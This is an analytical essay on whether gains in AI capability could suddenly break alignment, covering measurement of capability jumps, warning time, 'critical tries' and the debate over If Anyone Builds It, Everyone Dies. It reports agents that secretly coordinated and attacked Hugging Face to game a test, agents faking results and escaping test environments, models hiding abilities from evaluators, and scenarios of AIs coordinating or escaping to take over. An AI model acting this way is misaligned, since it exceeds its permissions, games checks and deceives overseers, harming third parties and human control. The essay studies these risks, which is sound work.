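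All these experiments are limited as evidence about a sharp left turn, because they change a model's character by giving it bad examples or rewards, while its general abilities stay about the same or get slightly worse. They show that alignment can fail broadly and quickly, but not that becoming more capable makes it fail.

Fine-tuning studies come closest to testing whether alignment would fail once or at every step when they compare models of different sizes, but their results conflict. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between misalignment and size in models of up to 70 billion. The two newest models they tested, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.8, were the least affected, though this may be true of Qwen3.8 only because the fine-tuning method applied to too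 little of its unusual network.

### Whether alignment might generalise further

Some researchers expect alignment to keep up with capabilities or even outpace them. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that judging an outcome is usually much easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. In AI training, the reward model, which scores a system's answers, is often a small addition to a much larger network and works well without much effort.

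Millidge also notes that human writing is full of discussion about values, so language models learn about them with little extra training. An AI that is unsure whether something is good can be cautious and assume that it is bad. Being unsure how to build something is harder to deal with, because caution alone won't get it built.

On this view, people can give an AI preferences about things nobody can do yet. Byrnes, summarising the argument, says he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is definitely against it.

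Pope, who also takes this side, argues that training a model to act a certain way mostly makes it more likely to act in similar ways in similar circumstances. One reader agreed that small advances probably wouldn't break alignment, but thought large ones might, because more of the system would change at once. If that is right, several small steps would be safer than one jump of the same total size, even if researchers had no extra time between them.

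Millidge argues more convincingly that AIs will understand human values than that they will act on them, and he acknowledges some of the difficulty. He doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the parts of an AI that act without planning. A powerful system might also find actions that a weaker reward model wrongly scores as excellent. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes a similar distinction. It predicts, as Soares does, that aligned behaviour will generalise less well than intelligent behaviour, but argues that the main problem won't be AIs that are confused about what their supervisors want.

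Byrnes accepts that an AI with a robust desire to be helpful could let that desire guide it in many new situations. He doubts that the desire would stay robust in a system that keeps finding new ideas and options. Today, people take part in nearly every step of an AI's work, so they can say what they think of new options as they come up. He expects this involvement to end once AIs can make discoveries without people.

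He is less certain about an AI that uses its creativity only on technical problems. It might also start to rethink its own goals, but he doesn't think this case is fine by default or certain to fail.

Byrnes adds that today's language models can't settle the question, because the change he has in mind hasn't happened yet. That may be true, but it makes his view very hard to test beforehand. If alignment methods kept working through several large gains in ability, that should still count as some evidence for Millidge and Pope's view.

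### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how far apart understanding and motivation can be. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol, and others used an unreleased model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, communicated through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

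Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of flaws in the test. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help the others.

So they knew what people would think of their actions, as Millidge would predict, and it didn't stop them.

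Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, comes close to calling the incident a small left turn. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she compares it with the typical publicly known case of six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or looked up answers. She sees a jump in the agents' number, cooperation, ambition and willingness to deceive. She thinks the incident was more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover. She worries that another jump like it could lead agents to try to keep a secret, lasting presence inside an AI company.

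A more ordinary explanation is that the agents were pursuing a high score, which training had rewarded. OpenAI's technical report on the incident calls such cheating a common problem in training and testing, and adds that persistence is valuable but can make misalignment worse. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that METR couldn't confidently measure its abilities. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users, broke out of test environments or faked results.

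The number of agents matters as well. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one of 200 agents does so is about 2%. With 20,000 agents, it is 86%. The result for the whole group can therefore change abruptly even if no agent has become less aligned. But this doesn't explain why so many others joined in. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

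Cotra's strongest evidence for something new is that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do. But many of these agents had little to lose, because they had nearly used up their budgets or already expected to fail.

The incident looks more like familiar cheating by more capable and far more numerous systems than like a small left turn. It also fits one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, in which a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Calling the incident a left turn would take evidence that a gain in ability had broken alignment that used to hold. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other situations.

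The large attack also followed a smaller failure, rather than coming in one jump from good behaviour. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. The company had about two months to deal with this, but either nobody noticed it or nobody fixed it in time.

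## Measurements that could tell one jump from several

A first sharp rise in an AI's abilities looks the same whether or not others will follow. People can conclude that it was the only one once enough time has passed without another, and how long that takes depends on how far apart they expect the steps to be. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance of a second step, and that if it comes, it will take three months on average, with the same chance each week until it does. The probability that a second step is still to come falls to 27% after three months without one, 12% after six months and 5% after nine. So it could take most of a year to be fairly sure that no second step is coming.

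Better measurement can't shorten that wait, but it can sometimes show that an apparent single rise was two.

### Two rises that look like one

Suppose an ability rises in two equal S-shaped steps, each taking 30 days to get from 10% to 90% of its height. Each step follows the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where m is its midpoint. The climb from 10% to 90% takes 2 ln 9/k, or about 4.39/k, so k is about 0.146 per day.

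A plot of the growth rate shows two steps only if it has two peaks with a dip between them. If p is the completed share of a rise, its growth rate is kp(1 − p). By symmetry, the combined growth rate has zero slope halfway between the two midpoints. That point is a dip only if both growth-rate curves bend upwards there. The earlier rise's curve starts to bend upwards when 1 − 6p + 6p² = 0, at p ≈ 0.79, which is ln(2 + √3)/k ≈ 1.32/k after its midpoint. The two midpoints must therefore be more than twice that far apart, or 2.63/k, which is 0.6 of the rise time, or about 18 days.

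| Days between midpoints | Dip between the two peaks | Chance that both midpoints fall between the same two tests, 60 days apart |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | None | 75% |
| 18 | None | 70% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 67% |
| 30 | 31% | 50% |
| 45 | 73% | 25% |

If the steps are just over 18 days apart, the dip between them is far too shallow to notice in real data. Even if they are 30 days apart, frequent tests might not reveal it. Tests every ten days could show gains of 37%, 30%, 30% and 37% of one step's height. If each score were typically off by 3% of that height, the noise would be about as large as the dip.

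The last column is for a company that tests its models only at release, every 60 days. Two midpoints 18 days apart fall between the same two tests 70% of the time (1 − 18/60), so the company can't tell whether there was one step or two. In the other 30%, one test falls between the midpoints, but the company still can't tell, because a single slower rise could produce the same intermediate score.

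Sixty days is a realistic interval between releases. OpenAI's main models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 came out 56 days apart on average, with gaps of 28 to 98 days, according to the release dates Epoch AI lists. The scores are also imprecise. The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, so 18 days of progress adds about 0.7 points. The 90% confidence intervals for recent leading models are about 6 points wide.

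### What each view predicts

| Test | One jump | Several close steps | Fast progress without jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many checkpoints from one training run | Most abilities leap between neighbouring checkpoints, however close these are | Separate rises with flatter stretches between them | Closer checkpoints always reveal systems in between |
| Dates when different domains speed up | The same date in most domains | Several dates, by domain or in shared bursts | Gradual bends without clear dates |
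| Supplying one missing ability | Most other abilities rise sharply | Some rise until another weakness limits them | Modest gains |
| Forecasts from smaller models | Good, then badly wrong in most domains at once | Wrong at each step, better in between | Small errors, or steady errors in one direction |
| Statistical tests for breaks in a trend | One large break | Two or more breaks | A smooth curve or a gentle bend |

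Most of these tests can distinguish the views only after a jump, because until then someone who expects one and someone who expects smooth progress may predict the same data. The exception is supplying a missing ability, since researchers can try to cause the rise themselves while the system is still weak.

### Checkpoints from a single run

A developer can check whether a leap in capability is a true jump by saving checkpoints closer together. If capability is rising continuously, halving the time between checkpoints roughly halves the largest gain from one to the next, once the checkpoints are close enough. A leap in most domains that stayed the same size at any spacing would be strong evidence against fast progress without jumps. If the leap broke up into smaller gains, that would be evidence against a single jump, provided that people could use the intermediate systems.

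Widely spaced checkpoints can make separate changes look like one. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares ten published checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion parameters. In Pythia 1B, induction heads appeared at the same checkpoint as heads that send much of their attention to the start of the text. More closely spaced checkpoints might reveal two separate transitions, as there were in models trained on other data.

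Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found a model between two such changes. After 1 billion training tokens, the open model OLMo-2 had attention heads that record the previous token, but it couldn't yet continue repeated sequences, which also requires induction heads. It could do this by 21 billion tokens.

Binary search takes less compute to find when an ability appears, but it can't count steps. Baherwani and colleagues needed about eight of Pythia's 154 checkpoints to find where a model's answer first becomes right. The method assumes that the answer changes once and stays right. That held in their experiments, but Howe found that a Pythia model with 70 million parameters lost much of its induction ability late in training. If an ability rose again after a loss like that, binary search would miss the second rise.

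Researchers have begun to do this with more practical skills. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes testing nine checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model on real software problems, and the tests could distinguish the stages of training. The most useful version of this test would cover many domains at closely spaced checkpoints of a frontier model, but no company seems to have published such results.

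### When different domains speed up

If domains share a core or a bottleneck, progress in them should speed up at the same time. This happened in the training of *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and search. Its developers gave each checkpoint the same brief fine-tuning before testing it. Scores in mathematics, coding, following instructions and general knowledge all rose by 28 to 43 percentage points between the start and end of mid-training, a later stage of training.

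That looks like a shared leap, but the developers had begun a new stage of training, which could have improved the skills separately. They also tested four intermediate checkpoints, so the change did not happen without systems in between. They fine-tuned the last checkpoint for longer than the others, which may have exaggerated the rise. Simultaneous improvement across domains is good evidence for a common core only if no change in training affected all the domains at once.

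Dates from different models are less precise. Epoch AI dates an acceleration to April 2024 on its own index and to October 2024 on METR's time horizon. These could be two events or two rough estimates of one, and the data are too imprecise to tell which. If better data showed clear breaks many months apart, the claim of a single jump in most domains would be hard to defend.

Breaks can also come at different times in different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Both companies could have sped up for the same reason, by adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning at different times. METR instead attributes most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI's help with research. A second clear break within one company would be much better evidence for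 a series of steps than one break in each.

### Supplying one missing ability

Memory is an obvious candidate, since both Byrnes and Yudkowsky's book suggest that some lasting form of learning may be missing. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on linked tasks spread over several sessions. Agents with an active memory system completed over 80% of the tasks, while agents that could only reread a long text completed about 45%. The effect is large, but memory was bound to matter because the tasks depended on earlier sessions.

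Results are less even elsewhere. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a memory system improved an agent in all three domains tested, most in airline tasks. Advice from a second model without lasting memory helped with telecoms but made the airline results worse. *LiveMACE* (2026) compares five models in financial markets with and without memory. All five had smaller extreme losses with memory, but they used it very differently. GPT-5.4, for example, searched its memory 332 times and stored only one item.

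If a lack of notes were the only bottleneck, these additions should have produced sharp gains in nearly everything. They didn't, which is mild evidence against a jump from this kind of memory. We can infer little from this about the kind Byrnes has in mind, because a notebook doesn't change what the network itself has learned.

Researchers have also trained models in one domain and tested them in others. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training in other domains improved models' performance in mathematics, coding and science, but helped little with logic, simulation and work with tables. *When Domains Interact* (2026) similarly found that performance improved most easily in mathematics, less easily in science, and hardly at all in logic and puzzles.

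Other experiments had different results. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training raised average puzzle scores from 9% to between 21% and 24%, but made coding worse. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports gains of 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry from training on algorithmic tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to other tasks better than training models to imitate worked answers. Imitation often made models worse at tasks that don't need reasoning.

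Skills clearly overlap, but not enough for training in one domain to improve skills in all the others. Models probably improve so easily at mathematics, coding and science partly because they already know a lot about these subjects, and training brings that knowledge out. This fits the bottleneck argument, including the limit on gains that it implies.

A stronger test would compare eight versions of a system, one for each combination of memory, longer reasoning and delegation, including none of them. The results would show whether performance follows the product, the lowest or the average of the abilities, as in the earlier ten-ability example. Nobody seems to have published this experiment across many domains. It would need scores that give partial credit, because under all-or-nothing scoring an AI with that example's starting success rate of 0.00006 would succeed only about once in 17,000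 attempts.

### Forecasts recorded in advance

Howe's experiments are the clearest example of a forecast recorded before the result existed. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds. The attention heads that record the previous token formed a median of 975 training steps before the models could continue repeated sequences. Before testing new models, Howe fixed a prediction that this ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after these heads formed. The prediction was right for all ten models with a different design and for nine of ten that learned a different artificial language.

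A rule based on the training loss ranked the original 30 models equally well, but gave only 50 steps' notice.

The rule also gave false alarms. Howe built a language in which the early heads were useful for another reason, then trained ten models that could not develop the later ability. The warning sign appeared in all ten. Requiring a second sign from the model's behaviour removed these false alarms. The gap between the warning sign and the ability was not fixed either, since it more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate. Across 80 runs, the sign instead came about 84% of the way to the ability. All this worked because researchers already knew how induction heads form, but they don't know how most dangerous abilities form.

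Forecasts of larger models' performance based on smaller models cover more abilities but are less reliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. At that rate, someone who tracks 50 tasks should expect about 30 to deviate from their forecasts even without a general jump. It would be much more informative if forecasts suddenly failed on many tasks that had been predictable.

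Poor tuning can produce a false jump. Lourie and colleagues tried many training settings, such as learning rates, at each model size. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries four random settings at each size has a 28% chance of finding a nearly optimal one for the small model and a 73% chance for the larger model. The larger model may beat the forecast just because it is easier to tune. The team needed 256 settings at each size for an accurate trend, and even then small errors grew when they extrapolated.

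A useful forecast would give a range of predicted results, and the forecaster would publish it before anyone tested the larger model. Repeatedly accurate forecasts across dangerous abilities would count against a jump within the model sizes tested. They couldn't rule out a new method of learning, which would follow a different curve.

### Breaks in a trend

Statistical tests can use existing data, but there are few data points and the analysis takes care. Epoch AI compared eight curves, and the results favoured a small step followed by a steeper slope. A company that releases models more often can seem to progress faster, so the researchers repeated the analysis with values filled in between releases. Their main conclusions held, both in that analysis and when they left out some of the data to test the ranking of the curves.

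As Epoch AI describes them, though, none of the eight curves had more than one break, so the comparison couldn't have found two steps. Adding more breaks would create another problem, because a curve with enough breaks will fit almost any data. Two breaks divide progress into three stretches. If each stretch needs three models to show its direction, the rough minimum is nine models, which would span about 15 months at one model every 56 days.

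dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, shows how much the choice of curve can matter. METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, assumes a bend without a jump. dprkay fitted a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, and this also matched the scores well. So although Anthropic's later models point to a lasting bend, they don't settle whether there was also a jump, and dprkay allows that the whole pattern might be noise.

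Epoch AI has also tested its method on simulated scores, where it reliably detected an acceleration. That is a useful check, but detecting an acceleration is easier than counting the steps that produced it.

### Whether the claim can fail in time

In his 2022 post, Soares raises the objection that the sharp left turn is unfalsifiable. He replies by naming in advance some results that he wouldn't count against it, such as a language model answering moral questions as well as it answers other questions. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AIs passing certain capability thresholds without a turn. He doesn't specify these thresholds, but hopes to recognise them when he sees them. Full superintelligence without a turn would also convince him, though he notes that this would come too late to be useful.

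Soares's claim can be wrong, but it may be impossible to show this in time. That doesn't make it false, since some real dangers give little advance evidence, but nobody else can check a threshold that only Soares would recognise. Since 2022, AIs have proved long-standing conjectures, an achievement that many people might have chosen as the threshold back then. Soares hadn't chosen it, so this isn't a failed prediction of his, but it is some evidence against a sharp left turn at an early level of scientific skill.

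People on each side could fix much of this by committing to results that would lower their confidence:

- *One jump.* AIs go from below expert level to well above it in most domains, including those without easy checks, and researchers can study systems all the way up.
- *Several close steps.* The apparent steps disappear under finer measurement, or a long steady stretch follows the first one even though AI does most of the research.
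- *Fast progress without jumps.* Closely spaced tests repeatedly fail to find intermediate systems on measures that people chose beforehand.

None of these results would show that alignment generalises. To show that, researchers would also have to repeat alignment tests at every checkpoint, but Soares expects scores on such tests to improve before the turn and give people a false sense of security.

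### Missing and misleading data

Old benchmarks stop registering progress as scores approach the maximum. If a first step takes models close to that maximum, a second will barely raise the score. On the MMLU exam questions, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. The 3.8-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 therefore covers more than half of the room that GPT-4 had left.

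A gradual climb can look like a jump to outsiders when companies don't release the models in between. Companies could reduce this problem by later publishing dated scores, even for models they never sell.

The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. METR (2026) listed this among its concerns in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. If a model deliberately hid a growing ability, its scores would stay flat and then appear to jump when it stopped hiding. Briefly fine-tuning the model before each test, as ZGCM-1's developers did, might bring out some of the hidden ability. Signs inside the network might also help, but only for abilities that researchers understand as well as they understand induction heads.

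These problems make outside observers more likely to count too few steps than too many. Saturated tests can't register later steps, and secrecy and concealment hide the systems in between.

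## How much warning each pattern would leave

The critical step is the first step at which people could not recover from an alignment failure. The useful warning is the time between a visible sign and that step, minus the time people take to notice the sign and respond.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI advances in steps 90 days apart, and a visible but survivable failure happens one step before the critical one. If people take 30 days to notice the failure and another 120 to respond, they will be ready 60 days after the critical step. In that case, several steps would give them no more usable warning than a single jump.

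Smooth progress can leave the same shortfall. Suppose failures become visible once an AI has an eighth of the ability it needs to take over, three doublings short. If ability doubles every three months, people have about 270 days and finish noticing and responding with 120 days to spare. If it doubles every month, they have about 90 days and again finish 60 days late. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about bacteria in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement. A colony that doubles every hour takes a day or two to become visible, then covers the dish within hours.

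The AI researcher Leo Gao points out in *takes on takeoff* that a single jump would also defeat methods in which AIs supervise slightly smarter AIs, because there would be no AIs of intermediate ability. Gao also notes that the time between a warning and the end could be negative, as it is in the 90-day example once we subtract the time to notice and respond.

### The chance of any sign

A step may also pass without any visible failure. Suppose three steps come before the critical one, and each independently has a 40% chance of a visible, survivable failure. The chance that all three pass without such a failure is then about 22%.

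| When the first sign appears | Chance | Days until the critical step | Days of useful warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 40% | 270 | 120 |
| Second step | 24% | 180 | 30 |
| Third step | 14% | 90 | −60 |
| Never | 22% | | |

The chance of at least one sign is 78%, but the chance of a sign that comes early enough is only 64%.

Assuming independence probably overstates the chance of warning. If there is a 50% chance that one common cause, such as deliberate concealment, hides all three failures, the chance of any sign falls to 39% and the chance of a useful one to 32%. Extra steps don't help much against a common cause. Even with ten steps instead of three, the chance of any sign would be just under 50%.

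Under these assumptions, a lack of warning signs is also less reassuring than it seems. If three steps pass without a sign, the probability that something is hiding failures rises from 50% to 82%. This is because three steps without a sign are certain if something is hiding failures and have only a 22% chance otherwise. The calculation leaves out the possibility that no signs appear at any step because the alignment methods work. People couldn't tell working methods from hidden failures by the lack of signs alone, so they would need other evidence, such as from examining the inside of the network.

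### More than one critical try

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examines what a "first critical try" would be. He ties it to the first time AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, and distinguishes four kinds of advantage.

| Kind of advantage | Definition | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AIs | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single AI |
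| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over together, and is able to coordinate | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and block secret communication between them |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose power if many AIs sought it within a short period, even without coordinating | Hardest to avoid, because cutting communication isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

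Carlsmith thinks people should try to make sure that no single AI can ever take over. The most obvious way is to have powerful AIs restrain one another, but he says that if nothing else can restrain them, the whole group may be able to take over together. Ordinary software, good defences and AIs that don't act as agents could do some of the restraining instead.

In his example of correlation, agent A escapes from a laboratory and starts to gather power, and agent B later does the same in another country without knowing about A. People may have dealt with A before B begins if the escapes are six months apart, but probably not if they are days apart. If noticing and responding take 150 days, as in the earlier example, a six-month gap leaves about a month to spare.

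Uncoordinated attempts could still come close together. A war or natural disaster might give many AIs a better chance of success at the same time. The first AI to act could also prompt others to act, either because its attempt makes the world more vulnerable or because they want a share of what it gains.

There may therefore be several critical tries. A group of AIs might gain a coordination advantage while no single AI has a unilateral one. After people get through one critical try, somebody may create another by building a stronger AI. Carlsmith adds that people may not know when the first is happening. There may not even be an exact moment, since each AI in a series could be somewhat more likely than the last to succeed at a takeover.

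A critical try can be unlikely to fail. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try because you couldn't learn from your mistake if the water contained a deadly poison. The Moon landing also had to work the first time, and it did, because engineers had learned enough from safer tests. Carlsmith thinks the main worry about AI is that safer tests might not teach researchers enough, particularly if AIs are working against them.

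One reader objected that people could lose control without any AI gaining a decisive advantage, because each improvement in AI gives them a reason to let it make more decisions. In that case there might be many warning signs but no obvious moment to respond.

### The dispute over the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Several reviewers replied that this isn't a convincing reason to expect failure unless AI makes a sudden leap.

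Clara Collier argues in *More Was Possible* (2025) that if progress is continuous, even if it is fast, people will have more than one chance. She thinks the book she reviews assumes that superintelligence will be so different from current AI that studying current AI is no use. She also points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, but it has spent years in that range.

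The philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar criticism, which *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes at length. ("FOOM" is a nickname for an AI improving itself explosively.) He thinks the book skips the most important period, between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. People could then use each generation of AI to help align the next, so they wouldn't have to align a superintelligence alone.

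In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, calls the book too "binary". He expects different skills to pass human level at different times, with more accidents along the way and no single moment of transition. He also expects people with AI assistants to get better at defending themselves as AI improves.

The book's story seems to support these objections. A company runs an AI called Sable on all its chips for 16 hours to solve hard maths problems, and Sable starts to plan its escape during the run. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) complains that the authors invented a new way of running AIs that produces exactly the sudden change they need. He says they seem to imagine one AI that "wakes up" too fast for anyone to notice. He has argued with them about this, but says he doesn't understand why they expect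 it.

Bensinger answers in *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) that the run is based on OpenAI's o3, which had just done unusually well on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. He thinks AI regularly advances in steps of that size. He also calls the story a soft takeoff, because Sable gets stuck at around human level and has to gather power slowly. This is a fair answer to the charge that the story needs an intelligence explosion, but a weaker one to Barak, who doubts that an alignment method would work one day and fail completely after a 16-hour run.

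### Before and after

The main reply is that the decisive difference is between AI that can't take over and AI that can, however gradual the change from one to the other. In the comments on *A non-review*, Yudkowsky describes this as the difference between failures that people can learn from and failures that kill the observer. Even if progress is continuous, alignment that works before an AI can take over still has to work once it can.

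The book's supplement compares this to choosing a dictator. You could test your colleague Bob by making him mock dictator of your town, but the townspeople could still beat him up if he abused his power, so his good behaviour would be weak evidence about what he would do with an army. In Bensinger's version, a general receives one new soldier a day. His army grows gradually, but eventually it is large enough for him to stage a coup, and nobody has tested his loyalty under those conditions.

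Barak replied that there would be many Bobs, each more capable than the last. One might run a town and a later one a province before any of them ran the country. Nobody would see a problem only if every Bob hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks, which Barak finds very unlikely. He accepts that people might explain away the failures, but says they would then have had "many shots and missed them all".

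This is a strong reply if AIs are bad at hiding their aims or if each generation wants something different. A reader described a case where it fails. Suppose AIs above one level of ability can reliably hide their plans, but can't take over until they reach a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the AIs below the first level, and their methods would have to work all the way up to the second. If the AIs also didn't mind which generation took over, each generation could wait for a more capable one to do it.

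If they did mind, they might be in a hurry. Another reader suggested that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected stronger AIs to follow. Nine times out of ten, the attempt would fail and give people a clear warning. Close steps could therefore make a warning more likely, because each AI would have less time before a rival with different goals replaced it. But if the AIs expected their successors to share their goals, close steps would make a warning less likely.

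Paul Christiano says Yudkowsky often confuses the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano agrees with the first claim but thinks people can learn a lot beforehand.

Defenders of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accept more of this argument than its reviewers expected. In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), the alignment researcher Max Harms says existing research is relevant but insufficient. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers know a lot about spacecraft, but they may still have time for only one attempt to deflect it. Harms thinks gradual progress is valuable because it lets researchers practise on easier problems, but it doesn't give them extra attempts at the real one.

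Collier later said in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that she had been wrong to describe the book's premise in terms as extreme as FOOM. She still thinks its story makes sense only if the first general AI is radically different from earlier systems. MacAskill, commenting on Bensinger's reply, asked how anyone could be confident that research would be insufficient, even with help from nearly human-level AIs and any extra time people managed to gain.

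### How many things change at once

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, discussed this question directly with Yudkowsky. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he recommends *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to general readers but isn't persuaded by its thesis. He agrees that the situation where mistakes are fatal differs from the one where they aren't, but he thinks the two might be similar in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

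Yudkowsky used a story about a dragon to argue that the problem remains however gradually AI improves. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes a comment in which Shlegeris complained that people kept switching between claiming that something would happen and claiming that it would happen even if progress were gradual. If the argument is meant to apply to gradual progress, it matters whether researchers could have found the same problems in weaker models by looking harder.

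Yudkowsky gave a rough example in which 24 things change between the safe situation and the deadly one. Researchers see early versions of 12, foresee another 6 and deliberately recreate them, and miss the last 6. A third of their solutions fail because of the 6 changes they missed, and he concludes that everyone dies.

Shlegeris didn't see why so many things would change, since machine learning doesn't normally have lots of massive discontinuities. He thinks the transition is frightening mainly because AIs may be working against people and waiting for their chance, and he wants developers to be confident beforehand that they aren't. When Yudkowsky asked whether he expected the problems to arrive comfortably, one at a time, Shlegeris said he didn't.

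Another participant questioned the conclusion, because two thirds of the solutions might be enough. If a system has three safety measures that each have a two-thirds chance of surviving, and it needs all of them, it has only a 30% chance of staying safe. If it needs just one, such as an alarm that can stop the whole system, the chance is 96%. But the 96% figure assumes the measures fail independently. If one kind of concealment defeats either all of them or none, the chance is only 67%.

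The book is right that every pattern includes a situation nobody has been able to test fully. A jump would make that situation much harder to get through safely, as the reviewers say, because more would change at once and researchers would have less relevant experience. The book's argument that there is a serious danger doesn't require a jump, but its near-certainty that people will fail depends much more on one, or on AIs that can hide their aims for a long time.

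### Whether people would use the time

Byrnes told Kulveit that people would waste a transition of a couple of years, because the problems would take longer than that to solve. He said thirty years would be a different situation. Alexander says that Yudkowsky and Soares also believe AI companies would waste any extra time.

Kulveit is more hopeful that developers would stop around human level, partly because he suspects many kinds of developers would want this control for their own purposes. In terms of the earlier example, Byrnes thinks the response will take too long, while Kulveit thinks developers can delay the critical step, which would make the length of the transition matter much less.

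*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives the example of OceanGate, a company that fitted its submersible *Titan* with sensors to monitor the hull. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The submersible made a few more deep dives before it imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. The company had 338 days to act on the sign, but it didn't help because nobody understood it.

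NASA did much better after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares credit this to engineers who understood the spacecraft well enough to work out the probable causes and fix them. They argue that AI companies can't do the same, because nobody can trace an AI's bad behaviour to the equivalent of a faulty wire. Their argument is reasonable for failures that arise from a model's general goals, but too pessimistic about simple failures, since researchers have found internal features that control some kinds of misbehaviour.

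They also expect people to draw the wrong lessons. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that the world needed smarter AI to defend against the next one. The COVID pandemic didn't lead to a global ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though many people suspected a laboratory leak. And after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to.

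All this suggests that a shock mostly speeds up plans people have already made, so preparing in advance has the same effect as extra warning. In the 90-day example, a plan that cut the response from 120 days to 30 would turn a 60-day shortfall into 30 days to spare.

MacAskill hopes that AIs will help with alignment, but whether that help comes in time depends on how much of the response they can speed up. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress will happen in one. Suppose the steps would otherwise come 360 days apart, and people need 120 days to respond to each. A fourfold speed-up would bring the steps 90 days apart. If AIs also made the response four times as fast, it would take 30 days, and people would finish before the next step. If most of the response consisted of political decisions that AIs can't speed up, it would still take about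 120 days, and the next step would come before people had finished.

### Reporting deadlines and early access

Current rules deal mainly with how quickly governments learn of safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days.

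Suppose a developer takes 15 days to recognise the failure in the 90-day example, then reports it on the last day allowed. Officials would hear of it after 30 days in California and after 18 in New York. If they then needed 120 days to respond, they would be 60 days late in California and 48 days late in New York. Even if they found out immediately, they would be 30 days late. Faster reporting is useful, but most of the delay in this example comes from the time officials need to respond.

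A deadline also can't help with a failure that nobody recognises. A 72-hour rule would have made no difference to the message boards that OpenAI's agents used before the Hugging Face attack, if nobody at the company knew about them or thought them serious.

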